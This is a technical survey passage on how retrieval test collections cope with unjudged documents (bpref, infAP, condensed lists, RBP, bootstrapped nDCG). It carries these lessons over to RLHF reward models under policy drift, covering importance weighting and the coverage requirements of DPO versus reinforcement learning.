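These results apply to preference data only by analogy, but the leave-out test is easy to adapt. A developer whose dataset mixes responses from several models could remove every pair that involves one of them, train a reward model on the rest, and measure how well it predicts the annotators' choices in the removed pairs. The baseline would be a reward model trained on the same amount of data with that model's responses included. This test can't be run if the dataset comes from a single model. Holding back a random tenth of the pairs is no substitute, because they come from the same model as the rest. High accuracy on them is weak evidence that the reward model will work on a different model's responses, just as a small leave-out loss among near-identical search systems is weak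 evidence that a test collection will score a different kind of system fairly.

The AQUAINT results suggest that more labels from the same model may not help much. If the model nearly always answers in one style, extra samples mostly add to that style, just as documents containing title words filled the AQUAINT pool. Preference data have one advantage, which is that a reward model can apply what it learned from one prompt to another. With 33,000 prompts and four responses to each, a style that the model uses 1% of the time appears about 1,300 times. But a style that it uses once in a million responses will probably not appear at all, and training can make such a style common. Meta's tracking of length, emoji and stock phrases is a counterpart to Buckley's title-word measure. Since sab05ror1 was only an average system, a policy can fall outside the labels by differing from its predecessor,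 even if it is no better.

The TREC-8 result is reassuring mainly for datasets that resemble TREC-8, with responses from many models and some written by people. A single-model dataset is closer to the pools of Yilmaz and colleagues, which were fairly reliable for evaluating unseen systems of the same kind but unreliable for another kind. By this analogy, the risk is modest if the policy is a slightly updated version of the same model, but large if it has learned a new way of answering. Open-ended prompts resemble the 2021 collection in that they have far more good answers than anyone can label.

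The 2021 systems that favoured old documents suggest a further check, which is to have people compare responses that the original model did not write. If the preferred responses in a dataset share an incidental feature of their source, such as an opening that one model often uses, a reward model may learn to reward that feature. Held-out pairs from the same source will not reveal the mistake, and fresh labels on the old pairs may not either if every good response the new annotators see has the same feature. At TREC, human judgments of documents from outside the old corpus exposed the systems' bias towards old documents.

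## Deleting judgments on purpose to test the metrics

When a test collection has too few judgments, its organizers can pay for more or, more cheaply, use a metric that depends less on the missing ones. To test such a metric, researchers take a collection with plentiful judgments, delete some, and check whether the metric still ranks the systems in the same order. Several metrics did very well on this test, but the result depends heavily on which judgments the researchers delete.

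### Random deletion and bpref

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, set the pattern for these experiments. They used three TREC collections, among them TREC-8 with 124 runs. For each topic, they shuffled the relevant documents and the judged nonrelevant documents separately, then kept the first 90% of each list, the first 80%, and so on down to 1%, with a minimum of one relevant and ten nonrelevant documents. They ranked the runs using each reduced set and compared that ranking with the one the same metric produced using all the judgments. They considered two rankings equivalent if Kendall's tau was above 0.9 and noticeably different if it was below 0.8.

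Standard metrics such as MAP treat an unjudged document as not relevant, so scores fall as judgments disappear. Buckley and Voorhees proposed a metric that ignores unjudged documents, which they called bpref, for binary preference:

bpref = (1/R) · Σᵣ (1 − nᵣ / R).

R is the number of known relevant documents for the topic, and the sum runs over those that the system retrieved. For each, nᵣ is the number of judged nonrelevant documents ranked above it, up to a maximum of R. A relevant document gets full credit if no judged nonrelevant document is ranked above it, and none if R or more are. The metric treats every relevant document as preferred to every nonrelevant one, so R relevant and N nonrelevant judgments give R × N preferences. When a topic has only one or two relevant documents, the formula uses very few of these pairs. Buckley and Voorhees therefore used a variant, bpref-10, for the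 deletion experiments. It raises the maximum for nᵣ to R + 10 and divides nᵣ by R + 10.

With all the judgments, bpref-10 and MAP ranked the TREC-8 runs similarly (tau 0.93). As judgments were deleted, the bpref-10 ranking generally changed more slowly than those of the standard metrics. Its tau stayed above 0.9 until only a quarter of the judgments were left on TREC-8, and until half were left on the noisiest collection, a set of 1.7 million web pages. The smallest judgment sets are a weak test of any metric, because at 5% of the judgments, 26% of the TREC-8 topics had only one relevant document left.

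A second experiment kept all the judgments but deleted documents from the collection. Rankings changed little until about half the documents were gone, so judgments on deleted documents do a test collection little harm. The counterpart in a preference dataset would be response pairs that no current policy would generate. These may do more harm, because a reward model still has to fit them.

### Condensed lists

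A simpler way to ignore unjudged documents is to delete them from a system's ranking and apply an ordinary metric to what remains. Sakai, in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, calls the result a condensed list and marks the metric with a prime, so AP′ is average precision computed on a condensed list. If a system returns an unjudged document, a nonrelevant one and a relevant one, in that order, the relevant document moves up from rank 3 to rank 2.

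The other two condensed-list metrics in common use, nDCG′ and Q′, can handle grades of relevance. In one common version, nDCG gives a document of grade g at rank i a credit of (2^g − 1) / log₂(i + 1), adds up the credits, and divides by the total for an ideal ranking of the judged documents. Q-measure, or Q, is closer to average precision:

Q = (1/R) · Σᵣ [C(r) + β · G(r)] / [r + β · G*(r)].

The sum runs over the ranks r that hold a relevant document. C(r) is the number of relevant documents down to rank r, G(r) is the sum of their grades, and G*(r) is the same sum for an ideal ranking. β is usually 1, and setting it to 0 turns Q into average precision.

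AP′ and bpref use the same information but penalize mistakes differently. To score each relevant document, AP′ divides the number of nonrelevant documents above it by its rank in the condensed list, then subtracts the result from 1. Bpref divides by R, the number of judged relevant documents, so when R is large, a mistake at the top barely lowers the score. Sakai gives the example of a topic with 500 relevant and 500 nonrelevant judged documents. Moving a relevant document from rank 2 to rank 1, past a nonrelevant one, raises its contribution to AP′ from 0.5 to 1, but its contribution to bpref only from 0.998 to 1.

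*A Further Note on Alternatives to Bpref* (Sakai and Kando, 2007) repeated the random deletions on four collections and counted how many pairs of systems each metric could separate with statistical significance. The table gives the counts for the TREC 2003 data, where 16 systems form 120 pairs.

| Metric | Pairs separated with all judgments | Pairs separated with 10% of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 77 | 13 |
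| AP′ | 77 | 63 |
| Q | 80 | 32 |
| Q′ | 77 | 61 |
| nDCG | 71 | 29 |
| nDCG′ | 71 | 60 |
| bpref | 69 | 47 |

A metric can separate many pairs and still rank them in the wrong order or show differences that aren't real. Sakai and Kando therefore checked whether the pairs separated with 10% of the judgments were among those separated with all of them. Most were, though on a Chinese collection 10 of bpref's 39 were not. The condensed-list metrics also kept their system rankings stable. On this evidence, removing unjudged documents looked clearly better than treating them as nonrelevant.

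### Average precision as a random experiment

Bpref and the condensed-list metrics can rank systems well without producing the score that complete judgments would have given. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, set out to estimate that score. They start by describing average precision as the expected result of a random experiment:

1. Pick one of the topic's relevant documents at random, and let i be its rank in the system's list.
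2. Pick a rank at random from 1 to i.
3. Record 1 if the document at that rank is relevant and 0 if it is not.

If the system never retrieved the document picked in step 1, the result is 0. Otherwise, the expected result of steps 2 and 3 is the precision at rank i. Step 1 averages these values over the relevant documents. In the earlier five-document example, the expected result with complete judgments is therefore 0.92.

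An expectation can be estimated from a sample. Suppose that assessors judge a random selection of the documents in a pool, and that one of the documents they find relevant is at rank k. Step 2 picks this document itself with probability 1/k, and the result is then 1. With probability (k − 1)/k it picks a document higher up, which may lie outside the pool or inside it. Inferred average precision, or infAP, counts documents outside the pool as not relevant. For those inside, it uses the share of relevant documents among the judged ones above rank k. The expected precision is therefore

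1/k + [(k − 1)/k] · [d/(k − 1)] · [rel/(rel + nonrel)],

where d is the number of pooled documents above rank k, judged or not, and rel and nonrel count the judged ones of each kind. InfAP is the average of this value over the known relevant documents, with zero for any that the system missed. If assessors judged nothing above rank k, the last fraction would be 0/0, so Yilmaz and Aslam add a small constant to both counts. The fraction then becomes one half. With complete judgments of the pool, infAP equals ordinary average precision apart from this tiny adjustment.

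In an example ranking, a relevant document is at rank 5. The four documents above it are one judged relevant (rank 1), one outside the pool (rank 2), one judged not relevant (rank 3) and one in the pool but not in the sample (rank 4). Three of the four are in the pool, and half of the judged ones are relevant, so the estimated precision at rank 5 is 1/5 + (4/5) · (3/4) · (1/2) = 0.50. Treating the two unjudged documents differently would give a different estimate.

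| Treatment | Calculation | Precision at the relevant document |
|---|---|---|
| Both count as not relevant | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| infAP | 1/5 + 3/10 | 0.50 |
| Condensed list, with both removed | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Both turn out to be relevant | 4/5 | 0.80 |

Yilmaz and Aslam tested infAP on TREC-8 by sampling the pool at random and comparing the resulting scores with MAP computed from all the judgments. They measured the difference as root-mean-square (RMS) error.

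| Judgments kept | RMS error, infAP | RMS error, bpref-10 | Tau, infAP | Tau, bpref-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.920 | 0.899 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.843 | 0.807 |

The difference in RMS error is large, but the comparison is partly unfair to bpref, which isn't designed to estimate average precision. The taus are closer, and part of that gap existed before any judgments were deleted, because bpref-10's tau with MAP on TREC-8 was only about 0.93 with no judgments missing. So infAP's main advantage here is that its scores mean the same thing as ordinary MAP scores, and a researcher can compare them across collections with different amounts of judging.

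### Judging the important documents more often

Uniform sampling treats a document at rank 90 like one at rank 1, although the top of the list affects average precision far more. Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz (2005), in *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*, show how much more by writing average precision as a sum over pairs of ranks:

AP = (1/R) · Σ rel(i) · rel(j) / i, for all pairs with j ≤ i.

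Here rel is 1 for a relevant document and 0 otherwise. Rank 1 is paired with every other rank, and the pairs near the top have the largest weights. Aslam and colleagues therefore gave highly ranked documents a better chance of being judged. They averaged these chances over all the systems, so that one sample could be used to evaluate all of them. To correct for the uneven sampling, they multiplied each pair of judgments by the ratio of the probability required by the metric to the probability they had used. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama's importance weights for preference pairs use the same ratio.

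On TREC-8, this sampling method and an ordinary pool of depth 20 each used 494 judgments per topic. The pool gave an RMS error of 0.036 and a tau of 0.953, while sampling gave 0.004 and 0.976.

Stratified sampling is a simpler version of the idea. The organizers divide the pool into layers, usually by rank, and judge a different share of each. If they judge everything in the top layer and one document in ten below it, each relevant document found in the lower layer counts as ten. Both methods require choosing documents at random. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) warns that fixed rules for choosing documents, and adaptive rules that learn from the judgments so far, have the same bias as pooling when a new system is evaluated. It is one of several works that build on random sampling for this reason.

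### Reporting a range instead of a guess

All of these metrics replace missing judgments with an assumption. Rank-biased precision, or RBP, can instead show how much the missing judgments might matter. It comes from Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, and imagines a reader who starts at the top of the list and, after each document, goes on to the next with probability p:

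RBP = (1 − p) · Σᵣ p^(r−1) · g(r),

where g(r) is 1 if the document at rank r is relevant and 0 if not. The weights of all the ranks add up to 1. The weights of the unjudged documents add up to the residual, which is the most that the score could rise if all of them proved relevant.

With p = 0.8, the first five ranks have weights of 0.200, 0.160, 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082. In the example with the relevant document at rank 5, the known relevant documents at ranks 1 and 5 give a score of 0.28. The unjudged documents at ranks 2 and 4 could add up to 0.26, so the first five ranks contribute between 0.28 and 0.54. If nothing below rank 5 has been judged, those ranks could add up to another 0.33. These limits hold whatever the reason for the missing judgments, even if the pool is biased against the system.

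However, if a new system returns many unjudged documents, its range may be so wide that it overlaps those of all its rivals. Researchers then tend to report only the lower limit, which again treats unjudged documents as nonrelevant. Park (2016), in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, notes that averaging over queries hides the uncertainty, and derives its distribution by assuming that every unjudged document has the same probability of being relevant. This makes the range more informative, since the unjudged documents on 50 topics are unlikely to all be relevant, but it reintroduces an assumption that a new kind of system could violate.

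Sakai and Kando raise a different objection, that RBP has no fixed maximum. With p = 0.95, a perfect ranking scores 0.40 on a topic with 10 relevant documents and 0.99 on one with 100, so topics with many relevant documents can dominate the average. RBP also did poorly in their deletion tests, separating 26 of the 120 pairs at 10% of the judgments with p = 0.95. But they tested the basic score without its residual, and the basic score is designed to fall when judgments are removed.

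The residual is hard to apply to other metrics, such as nDCG. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, give an example with two results, the first of grade 1 and the second unjudged. If no other document is relevant, counting the second as nonrelevant should give the lowest possible nDCG, but it gives a perfect 1.00. If the second document is really of grade 2, the ideal ranking would put it first, and the true nDCG is 0.80. The supposed minimum can be too high because a new relevant document changes both the system's DCG and the ideal DCG it is divided by.

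### When the gaps follow a pattern

A random deletion test removes judgments by chance, so a document without a judgment is as likely to be relevant as a similar pooled document that kept its judgment. Condensed lists and infAP both depend on this. Buckley and Voorhees said they assumed their reduced judgments were fair to all systems, and they warned that a good new system might retrieve documents for different reasons than the systems that formed the pool. They thought the danger was probably small, because only 70 of the 124 TREC-8 runs had contributed to the pool and bpref still agreed with MAP on all 124.

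But this problem is less likely to show up on TREC-8, which has little bias to begin with. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) tested several ways of choosing documents to judge on 58 TREC-8 systems that had not contributed to the pool, and found much the same trends as for the contributors. Agreement on TREC-8 is weak evidence about collections with a lot of bias.

Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, replaced the random deletions with two more realistic kinds, reducing either the number of systems that contributed to the pool or the number of documents taken from each. Under these conditions, the condensed-list versions of AP, Q and nDCG were no longer generally better than the originals, which follow the old convention of counting unjudged documents as nonrelevant. AP′ and Q′, two of the condensed-list versions,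 still did better than bpref and RBP in most cases.

In a lecture drawing on his 2008 study, *Comparing metrics across TREC and NTCIR*, Sakai explains that standard metrics tend to underrate systems that did not contribute to the pool, while condensed lists tend to overrate them. Such a system returns many unjudged documents, and removing them to condense the list moves its judged relevant documents up.

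Condensing the list would do no harm if the removed documents were relevant as often as the ones that stayed. Figures from Fröbe and colleagues suggest they are not. They simulated the absence of each group in turn on Robust04, a news collection with deep pools. About 20% of the pooled documents were relevant, compared with only 4% of those that became unjudged. The difference was smaller for ClueWeb09, a huge web collection, where 26% of the pooled documents and 20% of the newly unjudged ones were relevant. Judged documents near the top of a good system's list are relevant more often than the pool as a whole, so condensing the list in effect treats the missing documents as relevant even more often than the pool average.

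A truly new method might have the reverse problem. *Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) compares a neural model with older word-matching methods on newspaper collections. On two of them, the neural model's results contained about 10% fewer judged documents at every depth. The paper argues that ignoring unjudged documents would not make the comparison fair, because a newer method is more likely to find relevant documents that the pool missed. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without new judgments, because whether a condensed list overrates or underrates a system depends on how good the system's unjudged documents are.

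The number of unjudged documents is therefore a poor measure of how unreliable a comparison is. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), two runs can each have half their documents unjudged and still be fairly comparable, provided there is no reason to think the gaps favour one of them. Systematic gaps can hurt a particular system much more. In a leave-out test in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022), one team had contributed 5,857 documents that no other team had found. Removing that team's contributions made its own runs fall sharply in the ranking, whereas random deletion would have spread the damage across all the teams.

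Some systematic gaps do little harm. Deepening a pool drawn from the same systems, for example, mostly adds more of the kind of documents those systems already find. At NTCIR-7, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, the organizers first released results based mainly on pools of depth 30 and later extended the judging to depth 100. Sakai, Kando and colleagues (2009) reported that the two sets of results mostly agreed, but that enough rankings and significance tests changed that they considered the extra judging worthwhile.

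InfAP doesn't help when a new system finds relevant documents outside the pool, because it counts every document outside the pool as zero, however many judgments the pool contains. If the document at rank 2 in the earlier example is relevant and only the new system found it, infAP gives no credit for it, and the document also lowers the estimated precision at rank 5. If Sabir had stayed out of AQUAINT, the relevant documents that only its run found would have counted as zero too. Stratified sampling has the same limit, because its weights cover only documents that had some chance of entering the sample. InfAP works well when assessors have judged only a small share of the pool, but it doesn't correct for relevant documents that the pool lacks.

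The same distinction applies to tests of preference data. A developer might train reward models on a random half, quarter and tenth of the pairs and find that accuracy on held-out pairs hardly falls. This would show that the dataset has more pairs than a reward model needs to judge similar pairs but, as with any test on randomly held-out pairs, the developer would learn little about accuracy on a drifted policy's responses. Deleting pairs by kind would be a harder test, and it works even when a single model wrote all the responses. The developer could remove every pair that includes a long answer, or every pair that includes one of the responses an initial reward model scores highest, and then test the retrained model on the removed pairs. Training pushes a policy toward high-scoring responses, so removing them would roughly imitate the direction of drift, although it could not imitate responses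 that the original model never wrote.

### Bootstrapped scores

Fröbe and colleagues treat the missing judgments as unknown and simulate many possible versions of them. This is hard to do without changing the ideal ranking, which would make the new system's nDCG incomparable with other systems'. Suppose a topic has nine known documents of grade 2 and one of grade 1, and a system returns the nine together with an unjudged document. If the simulation gives that document grade 2, the system scores higher than the ideal ranking, so its nDCG exceeds 1.

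Their method therefore borrows grades from the pool instead of inventing them. For each topic:

1. Draw a grade at random for each unjudged document in the system's top ten. The probabilities come from the mix of grades in the pool, the mix among the system's own judged documents, or the average of the two.
2. Take that grade from a pooled document that the system did not return. If none is left, use the next lower grade available, or zero.
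3. Compute nDCG@10 with the borrowed grades.
4. Repeat this, typically 1,000 times, to get a distribution of scores.

The most common score is the estimate, and a high percentile can serve as an upper limit. Averaging the two sources of probabilities worked best. In the simulations with absent groups, the resulting rankings had a mean tau of 0.832 with the true rankings over three collections, compared with 0.801 when unjudged documents counted as nonrelevant and 0.773 for condensed lists. But on ClueWeb09, counting unjudged documents as nonrelevant ranked the systems best, with a tau of 0.821, compared with 0.716 for the bootstrap and 0.610 for condensed lists.

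The most realistic test used three neural systems that had not taken part in TREC-COVID. Other researchers had since obtained judgments for these systems' unjudged documents, so Fröbe and colleagues could compare each estimate with the score after those judgments were added.

| System | Unjudged documents in the top ten | Unjudged count as nonrelevant | Condensed list | Bootstrap | After judging |
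|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.633 | 0.555 |

The best run from the first round of TREC-COVID scored 0.679 with no judgments missing. Counting unjudged documents as nonrelevant wrongly puts ANCE below that run, and the condensed list wrongly puts TAS-B, which was much worse, above it. The bootstrap ranks all three systems correctly against the run. Fröbe and colleagues describe the bootstrap's estimates as the best in every case, but for TAS-B, counting unjudged documents as nonrelevant was marginally closer (0.074 too low, against 0.078 too high for the bootstrap).

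The bootstrap also narrows the range of possible scores. On ClueWeb12, another web collection, Fröbe and colleagues compared systems topic by topic and drew a conclusion only when one system's range lay entirely above or below another's score. With the widest range, 99.8% of these conclusions were right, but they recovered only 55% of the true orderings. Ending the range at the 95th percentile of the bootstrap recovered 67% of the orderings, and 99.0% of the conclusions were right.

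TAS-B shows how the method can go wrong. On the topics where between a quarter and half of its top ten was unjudged, its score was 0.597 both before and after the extra judging, so the unjudged documents had added nothing. The bootstrap estimate for these topics was 0.847, and the condensed list gave 0.875. Both were too high because the system's judged documents were very good and both methods treated the unjudged ones as similar, without using their content. Fröbe and colleagues suggest combining the bootstrap with classifiers that predict relevance from the text, which would make it more like a reward model scoring an unlabelled response.

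## Theory of a reward model trained on one policy and used on another

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of a model's inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same. In preference data, an input is a prompt with two responses, and the answer is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. Policy drift is covariate shift as long as the annotators' standards don't change.

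### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

Ackermann and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF. Let L_old(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs from the old policy, and L_new(θ) its average loss on pairs from the current one. Training on more and more old pairs leads to θ_old, the parameters that minimize L_old. The current policy needs θ_new, which minimizes L_new. By definition,

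L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new),

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step, while the policies are still the same. Extra pairs from the old policy don't close the gap, because they only locate θ_old more exactly. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training.

The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Suppose the true reward is −(ℓ − 2)², where ℓ is the length in hundreds of words, so annotators like 200-word answers best. The reward model is a straight line, r = θℓ. The old policy writes answers of 100 and 200 words, whose true rewards are −1 and 0, so θ = 1 fits the old pairs perfectly. The new policy writes answers of 200 and 300 words. The line predicts that the longer answer will win 73% of the time, but annotators choose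 it 27% of the time. The average loss is 1.04, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for each answer. The best line for the new pairs has θ = −1 and a loss of 0.58.

The curve r = aℓ + bℓ² can represent these preferences exactly, with a = 4 and b = −1. But the old data are not enough to identify it, because they determine only the difference in reward between 200 and 100 words, a + 3b = 1. Infinitely many curves satisfy that equation, some rising beyond 200 words and some falling. If the old policy had also written 150-word answers, the pairs would have determined both a and b, and the curve would have correctly predicted choices between 200 and 300 words even though no annotator had seen a 300-word answer. So old data are enough in the limit if the model has the right form and the data are varied enough to determine its parameters. In this example, failing either condition is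 enough to get the new pairs wrong.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a general version. They studied maximum likelihood, the ordinary unweighted training that reward models use. If the model is well specified, its extra loss on the new inputs is at most proportional to

Tr(I_new · I_old⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of old examples, and the two Fisher information matrices, I_new and I_old, measure how precisely data of each kind determine the parameters. No other method can do better by more than a constant factor. In the example with three old lengths, if annotators compare each two of them equally often, it takes about 80 times as many old pairs as fresh ones to predict the choice between 200 and 300 words equally well. With only two old lengths, I_old has no inverse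 and the guarantee disappears.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large enough to be approximately well specified, while Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are misspecified. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that ordinary maximum likelihood is no longer optimal, and that a weighted version is optimal in certain worst cases if the weights are bounded. The basic form of their theorem for well-specified models also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks in general.

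### Weighting the old pairs

The weights come from comparing how often each policy would produce the same labelled pair. With the old policy π₀, the probability of drawing prompt x and responses A and B, and of an annotator preferring A, is

P(x) · π₀(A | x) · π₀(B | x) · P(A preferred to B | x).

The expression for the current policy is the same, with π in place of π₀. Dividing it by the expression for the old policy cancels the prompt and annotator terms and leaves the weight w from the earlier section. Multiplying each old pair's loss by w makes the expected average equal to L_new. The terms cancel only if the mix of prompts and the annotators' standards are the same at both times, so weighting cannot correct for a change in either.

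Ackermann and colleagues also bound the error. If θ_w minimizes the weighted loss on N old pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_new(θ_w) − L_new(θ_new) ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

W is the largest weight any pair can have, and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the reward model could fit random labels on N pairs. For parametric models of bounded size, R_N and the whole bound fall towards zero as N grows. Unweighted training on old pairs offers no such guarantee. But W multiplies both terms, which typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so doubling W means that a developer needs four times as many pairs for the same bound. If scores lie between −1 and 1, C is 2.13. With 100,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the second term is then 0.018 when W is 1 and 1.5 when W is 81. A value of 1.5 is more than twice the loss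 from predicting 50% for every pair, so the bound is too loose to be useful, although the actual error may be much smaller.

A change in length alone can produce a weight of 81. Suppose annotators have labelled 900 short answers and 100 long ones, and that the new policy writes 90% long answers. Taken singly, a short answer has a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and a long one has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The effective sample size estimates how many fresh answers would give an equally stable average:

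(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900/81 + 100 · 81) ≈ 123.

The 1,000 old answers are therefore equivalent to about 123 new ones. The equivalent number is even smaller for preference data, because the weight of a pair is the product of two such ratios. If the old policy wrote both responses independently, 1,000 pairs would divide as follows.

| Pair | Number | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
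| Both short | 810 | 1/81 | 1% |
| One of each | 180 | 1 | 18% |
| Both long | 10 | 81 | 81% |

The effective sample size is now about 15, and what the reward model learns depends largely on ten pairs. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the general link between effective sample size and the chi-squared divergence χ², another measure of the distance between two distributions. The effective sample size is roughly the actual sample size divided by 1 + χ². Here that divisor is 8.1 for single answers and 8.1², or about 66, for pairs.

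To limit the damage from large weights, Ackermann and colleagues raise all weights to a power η between 0 and 1, which makes them more equal but brings back some bias. Their language-model experiments used η = 0.001, which turns a weight of 81 into 1.004 and a weight of 10⁴³ into only about 1.1. The training improvements they report are therefore weak evidence for the full correction. They also examine weighted preference optimization, a variant of DPO that can be used when π₀ is unknown because it weights pairs by π(A | x) · π(B | x) alone. They show that this weighting is correct only if the source model gave all responses the same probability.

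### Full support on paper

Weighting requires the old policy to give some probability to everything the new one writes. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models always meet this condition because softmax, which turns a network's outputs into token probabilities, never produces an exact zero. But the dataset must also be large enough to contain the rare responses that matter.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that reweighting needs a sample of about e^KL, and that this many is enough, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old. This holds if the logarithm of the probability ratio stays close to its average under the new distribution. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, trained models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens, and the trained policies had divergences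 of 27 to 69 from the reference model. By this rule, reweighting the reference model's summaries would take about 500 billion of them at the lower end and 10³⁰ at the upper end. For pairs of independent responses the divergence doubles, so these numbers would be squared.

The rule is only rough when a few responses dominate. In the earlier example, where training raised an unusual response from 0.01% to 69%, the divergence is 5.7 and e^5.7 is about 300. But a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. If it is missing, the other responses all have the same weight, 0.31, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, even though the sample lacks the response that the trained policy gives 69% of the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance seen in a sample to judge whether importance sampling has worked.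 The average weight is a better check here because it should be close to 1 but is 0.31.

The true variance can also mislead, because a sample size based on it may be far larger than necessary. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^KL is at most 1 + χ², and gives a case where the KL divergence is finite but the weighted estimate has infinite mean squared error.

An exact correction requires these sample sizes, but learning what people prefer doesn't necessarily. A policy that opens every answer with a new phrase is far from its predecessor in KL divergence, even if annotators don't care about the phrase. In the example of the curve, the old data answered the question even though it contained no 300-word answers. A large divergence therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is wrong, but it does mean that importance weights can't make up for missing responses.

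### What DPO and reinforcement learning need the data to cover

Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over all prompts and responses, where π₀ is the reference policy that generated the labelled responses. Global coverage means that this ratio is at most some constant C_global for every possible policy. Since a policy could give any particular response every time, the reference must assign every response a probability of at least 1/C_global. Local coverage requires the ratio to be at most C_local only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

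DPO provably needs global coverage, while reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of C_global · √ε for DPO and C_local · √ε for reinforcement learning, where C_global and C_local are the corresponding coverage coefficients.

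Their counterexample for DPO has three responses. The reference policy writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. DPO's implicit reward is β times the log ratio of the policy to the reference, apart from a constant. If β is 0.1 and this reward is too low by 0.01 for both of the first two responses, their probabilities are e^(−0.1), or 0.905, times what they should be, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third. The squared error is only 0.0001, and the loss contains no pair with the third response that could correct it. Because the reference never writes that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized reward is minus infinity. In practice, softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, so the penalty is finite. If the reference gave the third response a probability of 10⁻¹², the penalty would be about 0.24, but the policy would still write this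 unlabelled response almost one time in ten.

Reinforcement learning avoids this because it samples the policy's own responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the divergence can't exceed 2R/β. "Online" in this result means that the responses are new; the human labels are still the old ones. The bound for reinforcement learning can be too loose to be useful, although Song and colleagues say it is never vacuous because C_local is finite. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, C_local can be e^20 (about 500 million) or more, and ε would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁸ for the bound to mean much. The theory gives a good reason why DPO depends more heavily on coverage, but it can't be used to confirm that a particular dataset has enough.

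They also tested a fix that adds a KL penalty on unlabelled samples from the current policy to ordinary DPO. On the summarization task, this reduced a 1.4-billion-parameter model's divergence from 45 to 27 and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 46%. The win rate of a model twice as large rose from 44% to 51%.

As Ackermann and colleagues summarize it, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues (2025), shows that under distribution shift a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret, which is the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with the best one. For example, suppose that the unusual response has a true reward of −1 instead of the 1 that the reward model predicts, and that all other scores are correct. The mean squared error on the old policy's responses is only 0.0004. But the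 new policy writes the bad response 69% of the time, so the average true reward falls from almost exactly zero to −0.69. Weakening the penalty makes even smaller errors dangerous. If β is 0.05 and the reward model makes the same mistake about a response that the old policy writes twice in a billion attempts, the new policy writes that response about half the time.

Shifting probability to unlabelled responses can also be right. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the others. If annotators prefer the second to the first, a linear model infers that the third is better still. If each response starts with a probability of one third and the reward gap between neighbours is β, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The unlabelled third response gains probability from both labelled ones, which helps explain why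 DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. This shift is an improvement if the third response really is better than the second. In the example about length, the same reasoning would have favoured 300 words.

A more cautious approach is to distrust whatever the data don't cover. Song and colleagues cite work showing that, with such explicit pessimism, the data need to cover only the best policy, but the method takes too much computation for language models. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Cen and colleagues that takes less, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). When no new data are available, VPO adds a term to the loss that favours reward models that predict less improvement over a baseline policy, which in effect pulls the trained policy towards the baseline.

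### Models that compare two responses

A larger network can't fix every kind of misspecification. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three annotators and three responses. One annotator ranks the responses A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce this cycle.

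The paper proves that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives each response the correct average win rate against the policy that produced the data, even if its predictions for individual pairs are wrong. Suppose the old policy almost always writes B. People prefer A to B two times out of three, and B to C equally often. The model therefore scores A above C and predicts that people will choose A over C 80% of the time, but they do so only 33% of the time. If the policy had almost always written A, the model would have scored C above A. Each reward model is the best possible fit to unlimited, accurate data from its policy.

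A preference model predicts the choice from both responses together. It avoids this problem because, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true probability for every pair the old policy could produce. The researchers therefore expect that developers can keep a preference model from one round to the next and add new data to it, whereas they would have to retrain a reward model completely.

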